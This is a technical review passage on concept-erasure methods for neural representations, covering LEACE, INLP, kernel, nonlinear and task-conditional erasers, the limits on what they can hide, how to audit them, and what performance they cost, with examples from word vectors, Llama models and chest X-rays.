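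For five kinds of object, rotation lowered recognition of the target from 98.1% to 4.6% on average and left accuracy on other objects at 98.7%. The method can also erase many targets at once, using the space they span instead of matching each one to a substitute, since separate matches can conflict. Erasing 100 celebrities took 4.3 seconds and cut the share of images in which a face detector recognised them from 99.2% to 3.4%. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 97.5% to 94.4%.

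The tests differ, so these figures do not show that rotation preserves other concepts better than Zhang and colleagues' projection. Unified concept editing lowered the other objects' scores by 6.7 points in Zhang and colleagues' test but by only 0.2 in Sun and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues also note that a rotated target may end up between two meanings instead of matching its substitute.

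## What can still be recovered after removal

Most of the erasers described so far are designed to make the average representation the same for inputs with and without a concept, which prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept. A nonlinear classifier can still use any other difference between the two groups. Suppose a representation has one coordinate, which is 0 for every input without the concept and either −1 or +1, equally often, for inputs with it. Both averages are 0, so there is no mean difference for LEACE to remove, and it changes nothing. But the coordinate's absolute value, which a network with two hidden units can compute, identifies the concept perfectly.

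### Gender in the neighbours of debiased words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that projection mostly hides gender in word vectors. Deleting one direction out of 300 barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words. After Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

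"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested how much gender bias could be recovered from word vectors after debiasing. It excluded words with an inherent gender, such as "mother", and took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased of the rest, judged by the original vectors. When k-means clustering split the debiased vectors into two groups without using labels, the groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, was trained on 1,000 strongly biased words and classified 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing.

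Among professions, the correlation between a word's original bias and the number of male-biased words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

Giving gender its own coordinate did not work better. Zhao and colleagues (2018) had trained word vectors from scratch so that most gender information would collect in the last coordinate, which users could drop. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier still reached 96.5% accuracy on vectors without that coordinate.

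These experiments used the most biased words, so the figures for ordinary words would probably be lower. The clustering result also doesn't show that a concept survives every linear edit. The boundary between two k-means clusters is always flat, so a linear classifier could have separated the words at least as well. Hard debiasing deleted a poorly chosen direction, and deleting a better one would have removed this part of the signal.

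Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described indirect bias, but Gonen and Goldberg object that they did not measure how much of it survived debiasing. The main response was to choose the directions differently. INLP, which Gonen and Goldberg helped develop, learns them from labelled words. Later linear methods were also presented as protecting only against linear classifiers. In *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) found that after INLP was applied to GloVe vectors, a linear classifier recovered gender with 55.0% accuracy, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel reached 94.4%.

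### Erasure in a kernel's feature space

A method can go further by computing nonlinear features of the representation and removing a direction in that feature space. A kernel is a similarity function equal to the inner product of two such feature vectors, so an algorithm can use the features without computing them explicitly. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues solve the R-LACE game in a 1,024-coordinate approximation of this space.

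This approach can leave the concept recoverable, as a small example that is not from their paper shows. In the one-coordinate case from the start of this section, with the features (x, x²), the mean difference is now (0, 1), so erasure deletes the second feature and turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). But no representation has the features (1, 0), because the square of 1 is 1. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a network to find a representation whose features are close to the edited ones, with a penalty on whatever remains along the deleted direction. In the example, the best replacements for 1 and −1 are 0.5 and −0.5. Inputs without the concept stay at 0, so the square still identifies the concept perfectly.

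Before erasure, classifiers using any of seven kernels or kernel mixtures could predict gender from GloVe vectors with over 99% accuracy. When the adversary, a classifier trained to recover gender after erasure, used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, average accuracy fell to between 49 and 75%. The two lowest results, both 49%, are weak evidence of protection, because those two adversaries did equally badly after purely linear erasure.

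The protection did not transfer to other adversaries. With a polynomial kernel, the adversary's accuracy was 59% if it used the same settings as the edit and 98% if it used different ones. A network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy after every version of the edit, including the linear one. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that erasing a concept linearly in a feature space guards only against classifiers that are linear in that space.

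### Moving representations to a classifier's boundary

Iskander and colleagues use a neural network as the probe and let its gradient determine the edit. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a network with one hidden layer to compute a score f(z), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. It then replaces each representation with

z − f(z)∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖²,

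where ∇f(z) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. If f were linear near z, this step would move z exactly onto the boundary, where the score is zero. IGBP then trains a new network on the edited representations and repeats the step. With a linear probe that has no offset, the formula is the orthogonal projection that INLP uses.

The nonlinear version can hide a concept while preserving information that an orthogonal projection would delete. In the one-coordinate case, suppose the inputs without the concept lie very close to 0, half on each side, and the network computes |x| − 0.5. The step moves every input to +0.5 or −0.5, depending on its sign. Both groups are then split evenly between the same two points, so no classifier can tell them apart. The inputs with the concept keep their sign. An orthogonal projection would have lost it, because hiding the concept would have meant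 deleting the coordinate.

In general, each step is designed to defeat only the network that IGBP has just trained, so there is no guarantee against the next one. Iskander and colleagues compared several methods on GloVe vectors by training new classifiers on the edited data:

| Method | Linear classifier (%) | Nonlinear classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 |
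| R-LACE | 53.8 | 92.5 |
| Kernelised erasure | 60.0 | 96.2 |
| IGBP | 56.6 | 69.9 |

The nonlinear classifier was a support vector machine, which differs from the networks IGBP trains, so some of the protection transferred to another kind of classifier. Its accuracy of 69.9% was still far above the 50% expected from guessing. For BERT's representations of biographies, a network with two hidden layers recovered gender with 69.7% accuracy after IGBP, compared with 95.8% after INLP.

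### Matching whole distributions

Researchers can design an eraser to make the two groups' distributions identical, rather than to defeat one classifier after another. Matching only the means and variances is not enough. Suppose one group's values are −1 and +1, equally often, while the other's are 0 half of the time and −√2 or +√2 a quarter of the time each. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but a classifier that uses the absolute value can tell them apart.

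*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, from July 2025, introduces a method called LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection for this purpose. It measures the difference between two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is

average k(z, z′) within group 1 + average k(z, z′) within group 2 − 2 × average k(z, z′) between the groups,

where z and z′ are two projected representations and k is a kernel, which LEOPARD builds from Gaussian functions of their distance. With such a kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. In the one-coordinate case, with a single Gaussian of width one, the squared MMD is 0.35, although the means are equal.

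The user chooses r, the number of dimensions to keep. LEOPARD represents the projection as UUᵀ, where U has r columns. It adjusts U by gradient descent to lower the MMD, with a penalty if the columns are not perpendicular unit vectors, and then replaces the result with the nearest exact projection.

This training can leave a strong linear signal because it does not explicitly make the class means equal. The cascaded version therefore starts with an orthogonal version of LEACE, which removes one direction for a two-class concept, and then learns the second projection within the remaining space. On the biographies, the plain version kept 10 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a nonlinear probe could still recover gender with 58.8% accuracy. The cascaded version kept 50 dimensions and lowered the accuracy to 54.1%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender.

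An orthogonal projection can hide a nonlinear difference only by deleting every direction in which the distributions visibly differ, and there may be many. For gender, linear erasure deletes one direction, whereas LEOPARD deletes 718. On GloVe vectors, accuracy at recovering the concept was 51.8% after LEOPARD deleted 175 of 300 dimensions. For the race associated with the dialect of tweets, accuracy was still 57.2% when only 15 dimensions were kept, compared with 50% for chance.

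Akbari and colleagues avoid this restriction by training a network as the eraser. Their method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear features of the edited representation and of the label. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the representation and label are independent. Unlike kernelised erasure, Obliviator computes the representation's features from the eraser's output, so training reduces the dependence between that output and the label.

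Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the strongest of several nonlinear probes to near chance on three datasets. With the best earlier method in each test, accuracy stayed 8 to 14 points above chance. The comparison did not include LEOPARD.

The choice of probe may matter as much as the choice of eraser. The LEOPARD paper reports that after erasure with KRaM, an earlier nonlinear method, gender accuracy on BERT representations of biographies was only 2.9 points above chance. In Akbari and colleagues' comparison on the same kind of representations, no earlier method, including KRaM, brought accuracy within about 8 points of chance. The two groups may have trained KRaM differently, but stronger probes in the second comparison could also explain the gap.

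### How much information perfect erasure can keep

Destroying everything in a representation would erase any concept, so the useful question is how much else can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If X is the original representation, A the concept and Z an edited representation that is independent of A, then

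I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where I(Z; X) is the information that Z retains about X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. The paper assumes a finite number of possible representations, none of which occurs both with and without the concept.

If half of the inputs have a concept, removing it from X loses at least one bit of information. That is a small loss for a representation that carries hundreds of bits, but sometimes more must be lost.

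In the one-coordinate case, the limit can be reached, but only with a random edit. X carries 1.5 bits, and at most 0.5 can be retained. If an eraser replaces each 0 with −1 or +1 at random and leaves the other inputs alone, the result is independent of the concept and retains exactly 0.5 bits. A fixed function would retain nothing. Every input without the concept is 0, so the function would send all of them to one point, and it would have to send −1 and +1 to that same point to make the output independent of the concept.

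Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which a fixed function reaches the limit. They train an encoder that turns X into Z and a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and the concept label. Z does not need to contain the label because the decoder receives it separately, and a penalty based on HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, trains the encoder to leave it out. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of the concept, then Z retains as much information as any independent representation could.

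Simai and colleagues' proof assumes that each representation combines the concept with other content, that the two are independent, and that different combinations give different representations. The one-coordinate case breaks this assumption, since there is one possible value without the concept and two with it. They also acknowledge that training may not meet the theorem's conditions. On biographies encoded with BERT, their probes still recovered gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from guessing.

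### When the probe uses the wrong features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, criticise methods that delete whatever a probe uses. A probe trained to find a concept may also rely on features that only correlate with it. Removal can then delete information about those features and miss part of the concept. According to Iskander and colleagues, they also point out that each INLP step shortens the representations until they eventually shrink to zero.

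To illustrate the argument with an example not from their paper, suppose an "airplane" coordinate averages +1 for images with an airplane and −1 for those without, with a variance of 1 within each group. A "sky" coordinate averages +0.5 and −0.5 for the same groups, with a variance of 0.5 within each. The coordinates are uncorrelated within each group. The best linear probe for airplanes weights both coordinates equally, although only the first represents airplanes. Deleting the probe direction (1, 1) moves the average for airplane images from (1, 0.5) to (0.25, −0.25), and the average for the other images from (−1, −0.5) to (−0.25, 0.25). A new probe can still detect airplanes because these averages differ. The deletion also moves an image with only sky from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5).

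Mean Projection and LEACE delete the difference between the averages, (2, 1). By the equal-means theorem, this leaves no part of the concept that a linear probe could recover, whichever features it would have used. For a concept with two classes, both methods need only one step, which avoids the gradual shrinking.

The objection that removal deletes the wrong thing still applies to LEACE. It changes the sky-only image from (0, 1) to (−0.67, 0.67), which lowers the sky score and makes the airplane score negative. Some change like this is unavoidable because sky predicts airplanes in these data, so a representation that kept all the sky information would still contain information about airplanes.

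Simai and colleagues found the same effect in simulated data where the concept depended on one of three hidden factors. As they strengthened the dependence, a nonlinear probe for the concept stayed at chance on the edited representations, but the representations lost more information about that factor. The other two factors remained almost perfectly recoverable. This loss is acceptable if the aim is to hide the concept, but not if the aim is to test whether a network uses it.

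The theorem's guarantee also does not hold if the concept's correlation with other features changes. Suppose the LEACE edit from the example is applied to new photographs in which sky is equally common with and without airplanes. The average for airplane images is now (1, 0) before the edit and (0.33, −0.33) after it. If the coordinates are normally distributed within each group and the overall variance of "sky" is unchanged, a linear classifier can detect airplanes with an AUC of 0.76. Even unlimited fitting data would not prevent this, because the eraser was fitted to a relationship between airplanes and sky that no longer holds.

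### What an audit needs

An audit of a removal method needs three separate datasets: one to fit the eraser, one to train new probes on the edited representations, and one to test those probes. The datasets should not share people or documents, because a probe could otherwise identify the person or document instead of the concept. If the features that occur alongside the concept may differ where the eraser will be used, the audit also needs data from that setting.

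The probes must be new because an old one can fail merely because the representations have moved. Simai and colleagues give an example from a language model's representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts. Adding a fixed vector caused a probe trained before the edit to classify 99.4% of toxic examples as non-toxic. But probes trained after the edit detected toxicity with 100% accuracy, compared with 86.8% for the original representations. Adding the same vector to every example could not have made the classes easier to separate, so the edit presumably changed the two classes differently.

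At least some of the probes must be nonlinear, and these should be of several kinds, because kernelised erasure stopped one kind from recovering the concept but not others. Training results also depend on the random starting point. Simai and colleagues use probes with five hidden layers, train each one three times, and report the highest accuracy. They warn that the probe used in many earlier studies, with one hidden layer of 100 units, would underestimate what remains. However, they train each eraser with five random seeds and report only the one with the best trade-off between hiding gender and predicting professions. An audit should report all the runs, or choose one using data not used in the final test.

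A probe's failure to recover a concept is weak evidence that the concept is gone unless the same probe, trained on the same number of examples, succeeds on the unedited representations. The test set must also be large enough to detect small leaks. At an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.5 with 10,000, so a small test set could easily miss a leak that raises accuracy by two points.

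The right target for probe accuracy after removal is sometimes higher than the accuracy of a blind guess. In the toxicity data, a prompt's topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so an eraser that keeps the topic cannot push probe accuracy much below that. For gender in biographies, the auditor should also run the probes within each profession, where a leak can be larger than in the whole dataset.

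An adversary who knows the edit may be able to reverse it. One edit that Simai and colleagues tested uses an invertible map to match the means and covariances of the two groups. Newly trained probes then predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, about what one would expect from complete removal, because the topic still gives some information about toxicity. After the researchers applied the inverse map, accuracy rose to 84.9%, almost as high as before the edit.

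## What performance is lost when a direction is removed

Concept whitening reduces accuracy only slightly because its rotation deletes nothing. In its first tests, no network lost more than 0.6 points of accuracy on average. Projection deletes a direction that other tasks may use. The resulting loss depends on how much the task and the concept overlap, and on whether the readout can adapt to the edited representations.

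### The cost for a linear readout

Suppose the task is to predict a number with mean zero and variance one, such as a label that is +1 or −1 equally often. Let t be the vector of covariances between the coordinates of the representation and the task, and let m be the same vector for the concept label. With two classes, m is parallel to the mean difference. The best linear readout explains a share

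tᵀΣ⁻¹t

of the task's variance. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use the same expression to score how strongly a representation encodes a concept. After an eraser has deleted the direction m, the share falls by

(mᵀΣ⁻¹t)² / (mᵀΣ⁻¹m).

This formula and the figures below for the running example are new calculations, not published results. The formula is easiest to derive in whitened coordinates, where m becomes a = Wm and t becomes b = Wt. In these coordinates, the share that the readout explains is the squared length of b. Erasing the concept removes the component of b along a, so the share falls by the squared length of that component. This loss is a fraction cos²θ of the original share, where θ is the angle between a and b. Pont and Garth call this squared cosine the predictive overlap of two concepts.

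Erasing either of two concepts causes the same fractional loss for the other. If "airplane" and "sky" are 60 degrees apart after whitening, erasing one reduces the variance that a linear readout could explain for the other by 25%. The loss depends only on how correlated the outputs are between the best linear readouts of the two concepts from the network's activations, so it can be large even when the labels are uncorrelated in the data.

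In the running example, m is (1, 0). For a task with t = (1, 1), a linear readout explains 22.2% of the task's variance before the concept is removed and 20.0% afterwards, a loss of one tenth. The loss is this small because m and t are 72 degrees apart after whitening. The angle before whitening, 45 degrees, would suggest a loss of half. For a second task with t = (1, 0.2), the share falls from 40.0% to 0.8%, because almost everything that a linear readout could use for this task also predicts the concept.

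### Frozen and refitted readouts

These figures apply when the readout is refitted after the edit. Orthogonal projection and LEACE then reduce performance by the same amount. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that this holds for any two projections that delete the same directions, if the loss has a unique minimum and the weights are not penalized.

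A frozen readout keeps the weights Σ⁻¹t that were best for the original representations. The table gives its average squared error in the running example, where a constant guess has an error of 1.

| Readout | Task with t = (1, 1) | Task with t = (1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.778 | 0.600 |
| Refitted after either edit | 0.800 | 0.992 |
| Frozen, after LEACE | 0.800 | 0.992 |
| Frozen, after orthogonal projection | 0.840 | 1.689 |

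After orthogonal projection, the frozen readout for the first task explains 16% of the variance instead of the 20% still available. The frozen readout for the second task does much worse than a constant guess. Its weights on z₁ and z₂ are 0.47 and −0.33, and the negative weight cancels noise that z₂ shares with z₁. Orthogonal projection sets z₁ to zero, so the z₂ term has nothing to cancel and adds noise. LEACE replaces z₁ with 0.8z₂, and the two terms combine to 0.04z₂, which is exactly the refitted readout's prediction.

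The match follows from how least squares works. The output of a least-squares readout is the projection of the task's target values onto all linear combinations of the coordinates. LEACE then projects that output onto the combinations that are uncorrelated with the concept. Refitting projects the target values directly onto this smaller set, which gives the same result. LEACE therefore makes refitting unnecessary for a least-squares readout trained on the same data. For logistic regression or a deep network, this is only an approximation.

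Holstege and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They trained BERT to recognise 28 professions from biographies and then removed gender from the last layer. With the readout frozen, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.4% after SAL, the orthogonal projection from the part-of-speech tests, but only to 81.1% after LEACE. With a refitted readout, accuracy was between 81.5% and 81.6% for the original representations and after every eraser. These refitted accuracies had standard errors of more than one percentage point, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

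### Reading a drop as evidence of use

Researchers often remove a direction in order to see how much performance falls. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed removing a concept from a language model and using the damage to its predictions to measure how much the model relies on that concept. According to *LEACE*, they deleted concepts with INLP and tested how well the model then filled in masked words. Almost any edit harms a network, so they compared the result with the effect of deleting random directions.

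The random-direction control cannot rule out an effect through correlated features. In the airplane and sky example of a probe that uses the wrong features, a readout could output the sky coordinate and give the airplane coordinate no weight. By the cost formula, erasing "airplane" with LEACE would still remove 56% of the variance that this readout explains, and an experimenter might conclude from the drop that the readout relies on airplanes. Deleting a random direction would not reveal the mistake, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction hardly overlaps with the sky direction, so deleting it would barely affect the readout.

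Another possible cause is general damage, as in the second task in the table. After orthogonal projection, the frozen readout's error rises by 1.09. Lost information accounts for 0.39 of that, and the other 0.70 arises because the old weights no longer suit the input. Refitting the readout separates these two parts, but a refitted readout may use features that the original one ignored. Its error therefore measures what information remains and is weak evidence of what the network was using.

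Deleting more directions generally loses more performance. If k deleted directions are random relative to the task in whitened coordinates, a linear readout loses k/d of its explained variance on average, where d is the number of coordinates. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, which has 768 coordinates, with 18 part-of-speech tags. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. By the k/d rule, an unrelated linear task would lose about 47% of its explained variance after the INLP edit and about 2% after the LEACE edit.

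The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses part of speech. Belrose and colleagues edited one layer at a time and let the rest of the network run as usual. With INLP, performance fell most when they edited layer 6. With LEACE, the loss was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although part of speech is easiest to detect with linear probes in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the concept's causal effect is concentrated in layer 11.

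The evidence against INLP is convincing, but the conclusion about layer 11 is less certain. BERT has 12 layers. After an edit at layer 6, several later layers can recover part of speech from neighbouring words, but after an edit at layer 11 hardly any can. The damage could therefore grow with depth even if the network used the concept equally at every layer. Editing all the layers in sequence, as concept scrubbing does, avoids this problem but does not show which layer matters.

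### Preserving the covariance with a task

LEACE makes the smallest edit without any knowledge of the task. Holstege and colleagues developed SPLINCE, which adds a second requirement. (The name abbreviates "simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation", and one version of the paper calls it SPLICE.) Its matrix P must satisfy

Pm = 0 and Pt = t.

The first condition removes all linear information about the concept, and the second keeps the covariance between the representation and the task unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the representations least. No matrix satisfies both conditions if t is parallel to m.

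Like LEACE, the method whitens the data, projects and undoes the whitening, but the projection in the middle is oblique. For one concept and one task, let a and b now be the whitened directions scaled to length one, with cosine ρ. A whitened representation x becomes

x − [(a − ρb)ᵀx / (1 − ρ²)] a.

This expression sends a to zero and leaves b unchanged. LEACE subtracts (aᵀx)a instead, so the two edits are the same only when a and b are perpendicular after whitening. The SPLINCE projection matrix is the transpose of the matrix for the score-preserving edit that Canizales and colleagues use for images.

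A short calculation, not from the paper, shows that the second condition makes the average squared change 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large as for LEACE, where ρ² is the fraction of the task's explained variance that erasure destroys. In the running example, SPLINCE maps z to (z₂, z₂) for the first task, with an average squared change of 2.0, compared with 1.8 for LEACE. For the second task, it maps z to (5z₂, z₂), with an average squared change of 90.

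SPLINCE preserves the covariance but does not recover lost information. Both coordinates of (5z₂, z₂) are multiples of z₂, which still explains only 0.8% of the second task. SPLINCE restores the original covariance by scaling up this weak signal, which also scales up its noise. The frozen readout from the table would have a squared error of 20.2 after the edit. A least-squares readout can therefore never do better after SPLINCE than after LEACE, which already allows the best prediction still possible.

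SPLINCE can help when a readout is refitted with a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty suppresses signals that vary little, because using them takes large weights. If the penalty in the second task is five times the squared length of the weights, the refitted readout gives z₂ 50% of the ideal weight after orthogonal projection, 62% after LEACE and 96% after SPLINCE. In a space with many coordinates, SPLINCE can thus keep the penalty from favouring less useful features.

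Holstege and colleagues tested this case on biographies, with "professor" as the task and gender as the concept. They varied how often the two labels agreed in the training data, from 50% to 90%, and tested on data in which the labels were unrelated. At 90% agreement, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the task covariance and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLINCE's advantage over both methods grew as the association strengthened, in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of profession and gender with the lowest accuracy. The same happened when they removed language as a concept from representations of toxic and harmless comments. When they nearly eliminated the penalty, the differences between the methods vanished, as their theorem predicts.

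### SPLINCE in frozen language models

The other use Holstege and colleagues propose is in language models, whose last layer usually takes too much compute to retrain. They gave Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They aimed to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. Before the edit, one extra unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0, depending on the model. All three erasers reduced this factor to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no effect. The table gives the corresponding factor for the factual score.

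| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE retained more of the factual effect than LEACE did in every model, but in two of them it raised the effect well above its original level rather than preserving it. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of the 7B model, the factor reached 78.2, five times the original. The stretching in the running example would produce this kind of exaggeration. The exaggeration also appeared when they edited the pixels of face photographs to remove the concept of smiling and preserve the concept of glasses. The edit darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without.

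Whether exaggeration does harm depends on the task. On WinoBias, where the model has to work out which of two professions a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of three Llama models, but its accuracy then declined as the researchers edited more layers. They suspect the cause is the number of directions to preserve, since the task has 40 professions. They also acknowledge they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should beat LEACE.

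Pont and Garth's comparison shows no advantage for SPLINCE over LEACE. They reduced the representations to 128 dimensions and measured worst-group accuracy after erasure on four datasets. The two methods had identical scores on three datasets, and SPLINCE was half a point lower on the fourth. It would explain these results if the readout was refitted with little or no regularization. On Waterbirds, where the kind of bird is associated with the background, worst-group accuracy fell from 56.5% to 13.7% with both methods.

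Their remedy is to train a transformation of the representations that reduces the overlap between task and concept before erasure. LEACE then reaches a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% on Waterbirds. Pont and Garth prove that an invertible linear map leaves the predictive overlap unchanged, so the improvement presumably comes from a transformation that is nonlinear or discards information. Part of the gain may also come from training an extra component on the task, which the plain erasers did not have.

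### Why erasure leaves leaks within a task

Some loss of performance is unavoidable if the concept and the task are associated. In a study by He and colleagues, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but does not want to reveal which patients have a chest tube, since a tube shows they have already been treated. In the data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube.

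Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 1 when the condition is present and 0 when it is absent, with or without a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, which is possible only if the score also depends on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, or if it carries no information about the diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that when a two-class task and a two-class concept are associated, a representation can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each task group only by giving up its linear task signal.

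SPLINCE cannot avoid this conflict. Among examples with the same task label, the average covariance between a guarded representation and the concept equals minus the representation's covariance with the task, multiplied by the difference in how common the concept is between the two task groups. SPLINCE preserves the task covariance in full, so it must leave some concept information within the task groups whenever the concept is more common in one group than the other. Even when task and concept are independent, the concept can still leak within the groups, because it may shift representations in a different direction in each group and LEACE deletes only one direction.

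In the parallel case of fairness, equal average scores for two groups correspond to demographic parity, and equal average scores among people with the same true label correspond to equalised odds. These two criteria conflict when the label is more common in one group. He et al. suggest that erasing race or sex from medical representations would also suppress real differences between groups in how common a disease is.

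### Predicting who pays

The conflict reduces performance in comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. Let β be the difference in how common the task label is with and without the concept, here 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77. If the score separates the diagnoses by the same amount with and without a tube, guardedness lowers the scores of images with a tube by β times that amount. Comparisons between two images with a tube, or two without, are unaffected.

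For normally distributed scores with equal variances, He and colleagues derive the AUC for comparing a patient who has both pneumothorax and a tube with one who has neither:

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Δ is the separation between the diagnoses in standard deviations. Within a group, the AUC is Φ(Δ/√2). If that is 0.886, as it was for images without a tube before erasure, the formula gives an AUC of 0.61 for comparing images with both pneumothorax and a tube to images with neither. The AUC for comparing pneumothorax without a tube to a tube without pneumothorax rises to 0.98. But the counts in the dataset imply that fewer than 1% of all comparisons are of this kind, while 39% are between images with both and images with neither. The same shift may have contributed to the collapse on Waterbirds.

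This loss can be predicted from the original representations before anything is erased. He et al. tested the prediction on the 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using four image networks. The loss from comparisons across groups averaged 0.011 to 0.014 in AUC, and 0.031 to 0.039 among the most strongly associated third of pairs. The predictions were off by about 0.003 on average and accounted for 92 to 96% of the variation between pairs, compared with 41 to 53% for a regression on the strength of the association alone. The prediction does not apply to nonlinear readouts, which lost much less.

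### Erasing within task groups

Task-conditional LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, hides the concept within each task group but still lets the task predict it. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can already predict the tube with an AUC of ½ + β/2 = 0.886, so hiding that association from users who may learn the diagnosis gives little protection.

The method computes the covariance between the representation and the concept separately for each of the two task groups, which gives two vectors. It then whitens the representation with the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, projects out both vectors orthogonally and undoes the whitening. This is the same as applying LEACE to a concept with two components, one per task group. Each component equals the concept label minus its group average for examples in that group, and zero for all others. The method therefore makes the smallest affine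 edit that meets the new condition. Fitting the edit requires examples labeled for both task and concept, but a new image needs no labels.

They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, using representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays. They used different patients for fitting the eraser, training the attackers and testing. All figures are AUCs. Where the table doesn't name an attacker, the attacker is either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

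| Prediction | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear readout | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within groups, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE reduced the linear readout's performance by 0.176, and 73% of that drop came from comparisons across groups. The task-conditional version reduced it by only 0.042 and leaked about as much information about the tube within the diagnosis groups as LEACE did. It also performed better than LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808), so the readout's use of the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis does not explain all of the improvement.

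An ordinary audit, which tests all patients together, would have misjudged both methods. After LEACE, the attack still scored 0.771 within the diagnosis groups, so the representations reveal more than the diagnosis does. On all patients together, it scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, which would make the representations seem to reveal nothing more. Task-conditional LEACE would look leakier than LEACE in the same audit because it keeps the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway.

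The linear attacker did slightly better after task-conditional LEACE than after LEACE, which seems to contradict the task-conditional method's guarantee. This is probably due to sampling error, because only about 100 fitting images had a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. In a later, exploratory analysis, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images that the hospital would release. The linear attacker's AUCs in the two groups were then 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE. The LEACE results show the leak that the proof predicts, with little sampling error to obscure it. Neural networks still recovered the tube after both edits.

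The exploratory analysis also included an edit that, like Oracle LEACE, subtracts the mean difference according to each patient's true label. The edit was meant to hide the tube but made it easier to detect, raising the neural network's AUC within the diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944. EleutherAI had warned that edits that depend on the true label can have this effect.

The evidence for task-conditional LEACE is strong for this hospital, but it comes from a single pair of labels. On CelebA, the benefit depended on how strongly the two labels in a pair were associated. For the third of pairs with the strongest associations, the method removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons across groups. For the weakest third, the loss was slightly larger than with LEACE, by less than 0.001, presumably because the method deletes up to two directions instead of one. The average improvement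 over all 85 pairs was about 0.007, which did not pass the significance test He and colleagues had fixed in advance after they corrected for the number of tests.
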